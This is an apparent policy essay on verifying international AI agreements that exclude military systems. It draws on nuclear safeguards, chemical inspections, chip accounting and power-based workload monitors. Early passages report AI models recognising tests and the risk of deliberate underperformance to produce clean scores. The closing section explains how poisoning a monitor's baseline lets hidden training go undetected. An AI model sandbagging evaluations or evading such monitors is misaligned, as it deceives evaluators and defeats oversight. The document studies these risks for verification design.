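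Better instructions made a smaller difference in the published tests. On ExploitBench, telling Mythos 5.1 to keep trying raised its average from 11.8 milestones to 12.6. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A foreign evaluator who did not know about such a prompt would slightly underestimate the model.

Poor tools can have a larger effect. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Most participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But the teams had significant practical problems, which Anthropic thought might come from the product and its tools rather than the model's ability. A state with its own software engineers could fix many of these problems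 and get more from the same weights.

Computing budgets differ too. CAISI's hacking puzzles allowed each model about a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with those it reads counting for less than those it writes. The simulated network attack allowed 100 million. An evaluator could run the same test at several budgets to see whether scores level off. If they are still rising at the largest budget, a state with more chips would probably do better, and the evaluator should treat a clean result as weaker evidence.

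A model can also score badly because it recognises the test, or because its developer trained it to hold back. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 express suspicion that they are being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The news site Arab48 reported that China's official AI safety framework of September 2026 warns of models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. A model that recognises a test may not fail it on purpose, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance. But a government that wanted a clean result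 would have a motive to ask for a model that produced one. Evaluators should therefore be suspicious of a score much lower than the model's other results would predict.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the closest real case of a state testing a rival's commercial AI. Most needed no agreement, because Chinese developers publish their models' weights. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up had not weakened the model.

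In the first evaluation, in 2025, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading US models.

By April 2026, CAISI could estimate the size of the gap using a statistical method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, a model about eight months older.

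DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The difference from CAISI's estimate came largely from the choice of tests. On a public set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick tests that made the Chinese model look bad. A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated its rival's best commercial model by about half a year.

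Later models were closer in some fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, was similar overall to an American model about six months older, but in hacking to one only about four months older. A month later, Kimi K3 did better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but unlike the best US models, it never managed the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

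More recent estimates disagree less than they seem to. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train their models on the outputs of American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that the US could no longer count on a six-month lead in areas such as hacking. It mainly cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model matched Mythos Preview at building attacks, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That is still a lag of about five months, and the gap may be widening overall while remaining small in hacking.

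All these figures compare commercial products. CAISI draws no conclusions in its published evaluations about the models that the Chinese state uses, and could not have drawn many. The results do provide a good lower limit on the abilities available to the PLA, because any PLA unit can download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines, where it would have no outside filters, just as it had none in CAISI's tests.

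The tests do not set an upper limit on what the government's versions can do. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 without its trained refusals or after further training, and could not test models that Chinese companies had not released. It also could not know what tools or secret data a military unit would add. The gap between the Chinese and American armed forces may differ from the eight-month gap between the countries' best commercial models. If a Chinese unit installs a new model within days and an American one waits half a year for its supplier's latest, the two could be using models of similar ability.

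CAISI's tests also could not establish which models the PLA uses. The House committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, along with a classified annex. Testing a model's weights will not reveal a company's ties to an army, so evidence of those ties has to come from contracts, personnel, intelligence or similar sources. Without that evidence, an American official can't tell whether GLM-5.2 is related to a model the PLA uses or is just another Chinese model.

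Tracing a model's origin can be difficult even for investigators working in their own country. The committee points out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose where it came from. It spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, requesting documents and briefings from firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and concluded that much of the use was hard to track. A foreign evaluator trying to trace the origin of a classified model would not have the committee's powers to obtain documents and briefings.

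The number of versions adds to the problem. Arab48 reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent). The firm did not apply a company's results for its main model to other sizes and versions of that model. That was sensible for a study of disclosure, but an equally strict evaluator could never conclude anything about a government version. A reasonable evaluator would carry a result over when there is evidence that two versions are closely related, and trust it less the more one of them has changed.

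CAISI's evidence also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. The House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Beijing kept CAISI from downloading the weights, CAISI would need an access agreement to keep running the newest Chinese models on its own terms. Chinese testers already cannot download the weights of the leading American models.

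## What did nuclear inspections prove when military sites stayed outside, and does that carry over to AI?

Inspectors have checked civilian nuclear plants since the early 1960s, in some countries without access to weapons sites. Their record is probably the best evidence of what an agreement can verify when it covers only a technology's civilian uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body linked to the United Nations, runs the checks. Its nuclear safeguards combine accounts, measurements and visits, and are meant to show that uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use.

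### The American offer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, but does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their companies but not their American competitors, so the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection. Britain made a similar offer. DTIRP, a US Defense Department programme on treaty inspections, calls the two offers instrumental in getting the major industrial countries to accept the treaty. France, the Soviet Union and China later made offers too.

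The American agreement dates from 1977 and came into force in 1980. It opens every nuclear facility in the country, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The United States decides which facilities to exclude. It gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites, which the United States can change at will, and the IAEA picks from the list.

The IAEA has picked very few of the US facilities on the list for inspection. By 2017 the list had about 300 facilities, and inspectors had made more than 700 visits since 1981 to only about 20 of them, according to White-Horton and Lane in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. The list has included more than 250 commercial and other sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the IAEA has inspected 12 of those since 1980, by the NRC's count.

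The IAEA had little reason to do more. The United States may lawfully have nuclear weapons, and the agreement does not limit what it does with material outside the inspected sites. A clean report on a fuel factory in South Carolina shows that the factory's uranium is where the company says it is. It doesn't show the size of the arsenal, and nobody claimed it did. The NRC describes the purpose as showing other countries that safeguards would not put their plants at an economic disadvantage. The IAEA also got some practice, since it wanted to test its procedures on plants of different designs when it first inspected American reactors in 1962.

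Most of the visits were not to commercial plants. In 1994 the Department of Energy began to offer the IAEA inspections of uranium and plutonium that the government no longer needed for defence. White-Horton and Lane count more than 600 later inspections at five of the department's facilities, compared with 209 at 14 facilities from 1981 to 1990. A project at a naval fuel plant in Virginia diluted 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium under inspection. These inspections proved somewhat more than the commercial ones, because inspectors could check that a known amount of former defence material was not going back into weapons, though they still could not tell what share of the total it was.

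In the 1990s the IAEA wrote a model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations from states and gives inspectors more access. Many countries without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept it too. The US analysis of the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, records that the United States agreed, subject to a national security exclusion. That exclusion also covers the inspectors' new rights. The protocol came into force for the United States in 2009. A finding in the U.S. Code describes American participation as "completely voluntary" and intended to open civil nuclear activities to the same inspections that other countries accept.

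A government could open its commercial AI models for the same reason. Washington could more easily persuade French or Korean developers to accept foreign evaluators if American developers had to accept them too. That would address fairness between companies, but it would reassure a rival worried about American military AI no more than visits to a fuel factory reassured the Soviet Union.

### Submarine fuel

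The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but it allows some military uses of nuclear energy. A country without nuclear weapons may build or buy a nuclear-powered submarine. Inspectors can hardly visit the reactor while the submarine is on patrol, and its design is secret, so the drafters of the inspection system had to let countries remove the fuel from inspection for a time.

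Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, lets a state exempt nuclear material from safeguards while using it in a permitted military activity. The state must tell the IAEA what the activity is and promise not to use the material for nuclear explosives. The two then agree on when the exemption starts and ends. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

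Inspectors would therefore know how much uranium had left inspection and could later measure how much came back. In between, possibly for many years, they would have only the state's promise. A big naval reactor may hold several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kg of the uranium-235 in such material as possibly enough for a bomb.

Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on an arrangement of this kind in 2022, and Australia followed in 2023. No state had completed one before then, and no completed arrangement appears to be public yet. Australia's case is simpler in one respect, because it plans to receive its reactors from the United States and Britain as sealed units and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Brazil, which relies on a similar provision in an agreement it shares with Argentina, enriches its own uranium and is building its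 own submarine. The fuel will pass through several Brazilian plants before it reaches the reactor, so the negotiators have to settle where the exemption begins. If it covered the fuel factory as well as the submarine, inspectors would be unable to track the uranium at a stage when it would be much easier to take some.

Negotiators would face the same problem with a government version of an AI model. The exemption could begin when the ministry installs the model on a classified network, or months earlier, when the company starts to adapt it. Starting the exemption at installation would leave far more of the work open to an evaluator.

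Under Paragraph 14, Australia and Brazil would also have to declare how much material they exclude from inspection, whereas the United States doesn't have to tell the IAEA how much its excluded sites hold. This difference matters for AI because an exclusion of known size is much less dangerous to an agreement than one of unknown size.

### India's division of its reactors

India never signed the NPT, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. The United States then created a group of supplier countries to restrict nuclear trade and later stopped its own exports, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* recounts. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to reopen the trade. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones.

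India's separation plan of March 2006 covered 22 power reactors, some still under construction. Six were already under nuclear safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers had required it. India added eight more in stages up to 2014, which made 14. The other eight stayed closed to inspectors, along with the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and a fast breeder reactor, which can make more plutonium than it uses.

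India alone decided which nuclear facilities to open to inspectors. The text of the plan that Outlook India published lists the factors it considered, including the activities at a site, the security significance of its materials and its location, and adds, "This is solely an Indian determination." Since location counted, an ordinary power reactor could stay closed because of the facilities near it. According to a Harvard paper that Dawn reported on, India later told the IAEA that it had three kinds of facility: civilian ones under inspection, civilian ones not under inspection, and military ones. So a facility closed to inspectors was not necessarily military.

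Critics' main objection to the deal was that foreign fuel for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. Indian reactors were running short of uranium. Shortly after the July 2005 announcement, an official told the BBC that the country was desperate and had fuel only until the end of 2006. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar, Rajaraman and Ramana (2006) worked out how much uranium the deal would free for bombs.

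They estimated that India mined less than 300 tonnes of uranium a year and needed about 475. With a planned new mine, domestic supply could reach 450 to 500 tonnes. The table shows their figures for the years after 2014. The column without imports is calculated from the same numbers.

| Tonnes of Indian uranium a year, after 2014 | Without imports | With imports |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic supply, with the new mine | 450–500 | 450–500 |
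| Needed by the eight closed power reactors | 338 | 338 |
| Needed by the weapons reactor and enrichment | about 40 | about 40 |
| Needed by the inspected reactors that use natural uranium | about 300 | none |
| Balance | short by about 175–225 | surplus of about 75–125 |

No inspected uranium is missing in either column. The weapons programme could gain even if all the foreign fuel stayed in the reactor it was meant for.

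Mian and colleagues then estimated how much weapons-grade plutonium India could make with the surplus uranium. A power reactor makes weapons-grade plutonium if its operators take the fuel out early. Run this way, one 220-megawatt reactor closed to inspectors could make 150 to 200 kg a year, but it would use 222 tonnes of uranium instead of 32. The surplus would cover about 40 to 65 per cent of the extra 190 tonnes. Their July 2006 draft put the additional plutonium at 60 to 100 kg a year, enough for 12 to 20 warheads at an assumed 5 kg each. India was then making enough plutonium for about seven warheads a year.

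Critics abroad worried that imported uranium would free India's own for weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, a former senior security adviser in India, had argued for this in 2005, saying that India should declare as many power reactors civilian as it could so that they would run on imported uranium.

Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War?*, gave the fullest reply for the deal's defenders. India had about 78,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground. All of its reactors would need no more than about 36,000 tonnes, even if the eight closed to inspectors used a quarter of their cores to make weapons material for the rest of their operating lives. Those eight could then produce enough plutonium for more than 2,000 additional weapons without help from abroad. Tellis argued that the uranium shortage was temporary and came from too little mining and milling capacity. India was also separating only 24 to 40 kg of weapons-grade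 plutonium a year, far less than it could have, which suggested that it did not want the largest possible arsenal.

The two sides were mostly measuring different things, with Tellis counting ore in the ground and the critics counting tonnes mined per year. They agreed that the ore was there, and Mian and colleagues cited an even higher figure of 96,500 tonnes. But the ore had to be mined before reactors could use it, and the critics pointed out that local people opposed new mines and that two state governments had yet to license them. If the shortage had lasted ten years, the imports would have made a real difference to what India could build in that time. The critics were right that the deal freed uranium, but Tellis had the better argument about whether India would turn it into bombs.

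One of the critics, Rajaraman, partly changed his mind in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008), calling the worry about freed uranium "not completely convincing". He expected India's weapons-grade production to rise about fivefold anyway, from 32 kg a year to 167, once the breeder reactor was working. The breeder would need only depleted uranium, which India had plenty of. Running a power reactor for weapons would also require much faster refuelling than the existing machines could manage. He thought the deal could have prevented the increase only by putting the breeder under inspection, which India had refused.

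Events since then have been somewhat reassuring. India had expected the breeder to start in 2010, but it reached a self-sustaining chain reaction only recently (South Asian Voices, 2026), so the fivefold rise did not come on schedule. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) estimated that India's weapons plutonium had come mainly from small dedicated reactors, with less from power reactors. But India publishes nothing about its stocks and outsiders can't inspect the closed reactors, so the estimate is a judgement about what India probably did.

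India's inspected nuclear capacity has grown. In April 2026, 16 reactors totaling 6,380 megawatts were under safeguards and running on imported fuel, according to Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity*. India had 24 reactors totaling 8,780 megawatts, the Press Information Bureau (2026) reported in August. That leaves eight reactors and about 2,400 megawatts outside safeguards, close to the 2,350 megawatts left outside in the 2006 plan. India kept the right to close any new power reactor to inspectors but seems not to have used it, except for the breeder. The likely reason is that a reactor closed to inspectors can't use imported uranium.

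### Why partial inspections proved anything

Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. If someone takes it from a store, the store has a kilogram less, and this is what makes it possible to inspect some sites and leave others alone. For each site and period, the inspectors calculate:

*missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If the inspectors measure 441 kg, 9 kg are missing. The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Because the missing amount is larger than that, the plant's managers have to explain it. A skilled designer may need less than 8 kg, which is why studies of India often assume 5 kg.

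The method has limits even at sites that are fully open. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1 per cent, could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without anyone being sure. The IAEA therefore also seals containers, installs cameras and checks that the plant's layout matches the drawings.

Accounting also fails completely if the material never enters the accounts. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the older inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Baker adds that all the secret programmes the system missed were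 discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

Clean civilian accounts therefore support only the conclusion that the military programme has not been using material from the civilian one. A government that wants plutonium for weapons has to mine its own uranium and run its own reactors, which takes years and money, and satellites and spies can often detect it. In India the accounts support even less, because they show where the foreign uranium is but not what it replaced.

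Baker judges nuclear verification favourably overall. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, and he thinks that with enough preparation the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level states have managed before. But the nuclear systems with that record did not leave out military sites. One covers countries barred from having nuclear weapons and lets inspectors follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. Another consists of treaties under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's missile bases. A civilian-only AI agreement would be closer to the voluntary offers and the Indian plan, under which inspectors were never asked to find out anything about weapons. The stronger systems' record therefore does not justify the same confidence in such an agreement.

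### Weights leave no gap when someone takes them

Material accounting doesn't work for model weights, because someone can copy them without leaving anything missing from the company's stock. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second would copy it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

The inspector's formula would show zero missing material no matter how many copies of a model had left. A company that serves millions of customers also routinely makes thousands of copies, so an extra one would not look odd. There is no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold either, since one copy is enough and whoever has it can make more.

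An inspector could try to monitor the routes by which data leaves a data centre. If every route were limited to one megabit a second, sending out the same terabyte would take about 93 days. This may be a good defence against thieves, but it does little against diversion by the state, because the state is often a lawful customer. For example, OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos through an announced partnership. An engineer can also carry a terabyte out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

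The plutonium that the United States moved out of its weapons programme and placed under inspection cannot also be in a warhead. If a ministry retired a military model and gave it to evaluators, they could learn a lot from it, but they could not know that the ministry had stopped using it, because it could have kept a copy.

Copying an AI model has one advantage for verification, because the results of testing one copy apply to every exact copy, whereas nuclear inspectors can't learn how well a bomb will work by measuring civilian plutonium.

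### Computing capacity is more like uranium

A chip can't be in a military building and a commercial one at the same time, and an hour it spends on one job can't be used for another. Inspectors can therefore account for chips much as they do for plutonium, by comparing the total produced and imported with the total exported, scrapped and held in declared stocks.

The amount of computing in a training run follows from four numbers:

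*operations = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × time*

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common for training. A site with 100,000 of them, averaging 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), would perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

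That is close to the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2025. Developers seldom publish this figure, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). In the 90 days, the imagined site could do fifteen times the computation used for GPT-4, and it could match Grok 4 in about five months. Some training runs in 2026 are probably larger, but a government building a new site would also buy faster chips than the H100.

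Suppose two states agree to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors into every commercial data centre. If one state has a site like this behind its military exclusion, a training run there could exceed the cap in the site's first month, while inspectors found no chips missing from commercial data centres and no problems in the reports. The other state would suspect this, because 100,000 of these chips draw roughly 150 megawatts and such a site is hard to hide. But it would have no right to ask what the site was doing, so the cap would bind only companies.

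Even without a military exclusion, inspectors would have to count chips quite accurately. A cheat could reach 10²⁶ operations in a year with only about 8,000 H100s. In a country with a million H100s, that is 0.8 per cent of the total, so inspectors whose count was off by 1 per cent could miss it. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000, which would be easier to detect.

These numbers give a cap on training a threshold similar to the "significant quantity" in nuclear safeguards, but the threshold would not stay fixed. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and has changed little since the 1940s, while developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A limit that stopped a dangerous model this year might permit one in two years. The limit would also miss fine-tuning, which needs too few chips to show up in a count. Inspectors would learn little from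 examining a used chip, because it looks much the same whether it trained a targeting system or a chatbot. Spent reactor fuel, by contrast, contains evidence of how long it was in the reactor, so inspectors can catch an operator who took it out early.

Baker is more hopeful about chips than about other parts of AI, and limits his argument to training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He roughly estimates that inspecting them would cost no more, or not much more, than the nuclear inspections states already accept. The estimate assumes that inspectors can get in and that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to get around the rules. It doesn't address how to count chips at sites inspectors can't enter.

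The Indian dispute about uranium would probably recur with chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 domestically made chips, of which its companies use 60,000 and its army 40,000. It signs a civilian-only agreement that lets it import 60,000 foreign chips if they stay in inspected data centres. The companies move to the foreign chips, and the army takes over the 60,000 they leave behind. The army now has 100,000 chips, and the state has not broken the agreement. Defenders of such a deal could answer, as Tellis did about uranium, that the state would soon have produced more of its own anyway. That answer would be weaker for chips because they lose most of their value within a few years, so a temporary shortage matters much more than it does for uranium, which can be left in the ground until it is needed.

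### Calling civilian work military

A military exclusion hides work that was already secret, and it also gives a government a reason to bring other work under it. A company that wanted to train a model above the cap could take a defence contract, and the defence ministry could then declare the training run military and let the company use the excluded site. The engineers, data and purpose might hardly change. An outsider who objected would have to show that the work was not military without being allowed to see it.

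The nuclear agreements offer little protection against this. The United States can take a facility off its list, and India decides for itself whether each new reactor is open. Neither has to prove anything to the IAEA. India seems to have held back because a reactor moved to the military side would lose its foreign fuel. Negotiators could copy this by letting a state import advanced chips, or rent them abroad, only for inspected sites. This would work best on a state that needs foreign chips and badly on one that makes its own. It also has the drawback seen in the Indian case, since the imports that make inspection attractive would also free domestic chips for the army.

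Paragraph 14 suggests another protection. Submarine fuel comes back under nuclear safeguards when it returns to peaceful use. An AI agreement could likewise require evaluators to test any model from an excluded site before a company sells it. A company would then gain less from using a military site to avoid testing, though the state could still keep an untested model for itself.

A rule like this would catch the weights if they returned to commercial use unchanged. It would have trouble with a secret model that stayed on the classified side and generated training data for a commercial one. Developers already train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. If a company did this with a secret model, only text would leave the classified side, and the evaluator would be testing a commercial model when no declaration listed the most important model used to train it.

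## Can the excluded systems be checked without being revealed?

A government that would never let a rival test a classified model might still answer a narrow question about it, such as how many chips it runs on, if the answer revealed nothing else. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have developed two ways to get such answers from secret sites, and the proposals for AI draw on both.

### Chemical inspections with the secrets covered

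The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers military sites. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stocks, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a *challenge inspection* anywhere on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

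Managed access gives the host some protection. The host can put away papers, cover equipment, switch off screens, and have the inspectors pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for the convention's listed chemicals and their breakdown products. But if the host keeps the inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unconnected to the suspected violation. For example, a host that covers a radar console might let the inspectors take a sample from the drain underneath it.

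Britain practised inspections of this kind at its own military sites before the treaty existed, then argued for managed access in the negotiations. But no member appears to have requested a challenge inspection, even over Syria, whose declaration had serious gaps. So the method has worked in trials, though nobody knows how a government would behave if a rival asked to enter a secret site.

Section 307 of the United States' 1998 implementing act lets the president refuse an inspection of any US facility on the ground that the inspection may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members. If an AI treaty promised managed access to classified sites, a legislature could undo that promise with a similar one-sentence provision.

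Managed access would suit some AI questions, such as how many servers a site has, better than others, such as what a model can do. An inspector could count the servers in a room with every screen off and learn little else. But chemical inspectors have a list of forbidden substances and can test pipes and soil for traces of them, while no physical sample from a server rack would show what a model can do.

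### A device that answers only yes or no

The second way is to have a machine do the inspection. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let inspectors verify plutonium from dismantled weapons while its shape and exact composition stayed secret. The solution was an information barrier. The host puts a closed container into a shielded instrument, whose detectors measure the radiation. A computer inside checks the results against agreed criteria, for instance that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that its mass is above a certain threshold. The inspectors see only a green or a red light.

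American scientists demonstrated a device of this type to Russian experts at Los Alamos in 2000, so the measurement itself works. Getting both sides to trust the instrument was harder. The host has to be sure that it doesn't record or transmit the secret measurements, and the inspectors have to be sure that the green light isn't wired to come on every time. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. When the three parties ended the initiative in 2002, they had the technology and a draft legal agreement, but neither country ever put classified material under inspection this way.

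Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement can show in advance whether a system will do harm.

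That is true of a model's behaviour, but an instrument could perhaps answer other yes-or-no questions about military AI, such as whether a group of chips is training a model, or whether the file on a classified server is the one evaluators have already tested.

### What the Oxford report judges possible

The most thorough study of such questions is the 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack and colleagues. They deliberately chose four assumptions that make the problem hard. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. The last assumption means that any verification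 method has to be compatible with secrecy.

They then rated several types of agreement twice, once as if states adopted them today and once after five years of serious preparation.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
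| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fifth row matters most here, because a classified model for planners or intelligence analysts normally runs in a data centre. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. These estimates are rough and depend on governments wanting the result. Harack and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the necessary security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The "yes" in that row is best read as a judgement that nothing rules verification out.

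The proposals below are ordered from least to most intrusive, followed by checks in which inspectors do little or nothing on site.

### Counting the chips

A state could declare all its AI chips, including military ones, and let inspectors confirm the numbers without asking what the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

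In the high-tech version, each chip proves roughly where it is. Servers in known places send the chip a message, and it signs its reply with a secret key that only it should hold. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 150 km away. This can reveal only the chip's general area, so an army would prefer it to a visit from a foreign inspector. But anyone who extracts the key can sign replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips would need better protection against tampering.

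Armed forces may object to disclosing even an approximate location, since a rival could use it to plan an attack. Harack and colleagues suggest two ways round this. One is a sealed declaration, which relies on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that the file is unchanged.

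Suppose a defence ministry has 200 sites with AI chips. It writes a separate entry for each, with the address and the number of chips, and gives the other side only the 200 strings. Each year the other side picks ten at random, and the ministry has to reveal those entries and admit inspectors. If 20 of the 200 entries are false, there is about a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them is among the first ten. The ministry meanwhile keeps 190 locations secret. (The numbers are invented.)

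If the ministry has a 201st site and never writes an entry for it, this method has no chance of finding it. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for hidden buildings, because few companies can make the chips. Inspectors could then check the declared sites against the country's total chip supply. Tracking chips works less well if a state makes its own and could run a secret production line, or if it bought chips before the tracking began.

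The other suggestion is a data centre in a shipping container. Both sides inspect the hardware in a shared facility and seal it in the container, which the army can then take anywhere. Sensors inside use a network controlled by the army to keep reporting that nobody has opened the container. If it loses contact for longer than an agreed time, the army must bring it back for inspection.

Harack and colleagues call this idea speculative and point out some of its weaknesses. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake, see exactly when each container's sensors detected it, and calculate where all the containers were. Shielding and less precise sensors would help. Broken chips are a more ordinary problem, because replacing them would require a trip back to the shared facility. In a crisis, an army might well cut every unnecessary signal from its bases, and so appear to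 be breaking the treaty just when suspicion was highest.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A count shows how much a military could compute, but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Several proposed devices would check a simple rule, such as "no large training runs at this site", without reading the data.

The bluntest option is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that only answers questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything else. The army could still run a large model on them, but could not efficiently combine them with thousands of others to train one. The inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not see any code.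 Like a cap on training runs, the limit would not prevent fine-tuning, much of which can be done on 128 chips.

Another approach is to measure the electricity that chips use. Experiments on this have begun to appear in the last few months, and they are the nearest thing to prototype tests for any of these proposals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses recordings of the current that a single Nvidia H200 chip draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that its classifier, a program that learned from labelled examples, recognised training with 97 per cent accuracy in types of model it had not seen. When the researchers disguised the training in a way the program had not learned, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, although a second test brought it back to at least 98 per cent.

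Kimpson's monitor learns the pattern of electrical current drawn by the work the operator has declared, instead of the pattern of forbidden work, and raises an alarm at anything that doesn't match. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. On the test day, the chip ran 192 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, the shortest about five seconds long. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor caught the other 188, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

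These results are very good, but they depend on an honest recording of the permitted work. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the monitor to miss later training. In one experiment, Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, or a minute and a half of training in about half an hour. The monitor then missed all the training in one of the disguised runs and showed no sign of a fault. Inspectors could not have found the fault by running undisguised training as a check, because the monitor still detected nearly all of it.

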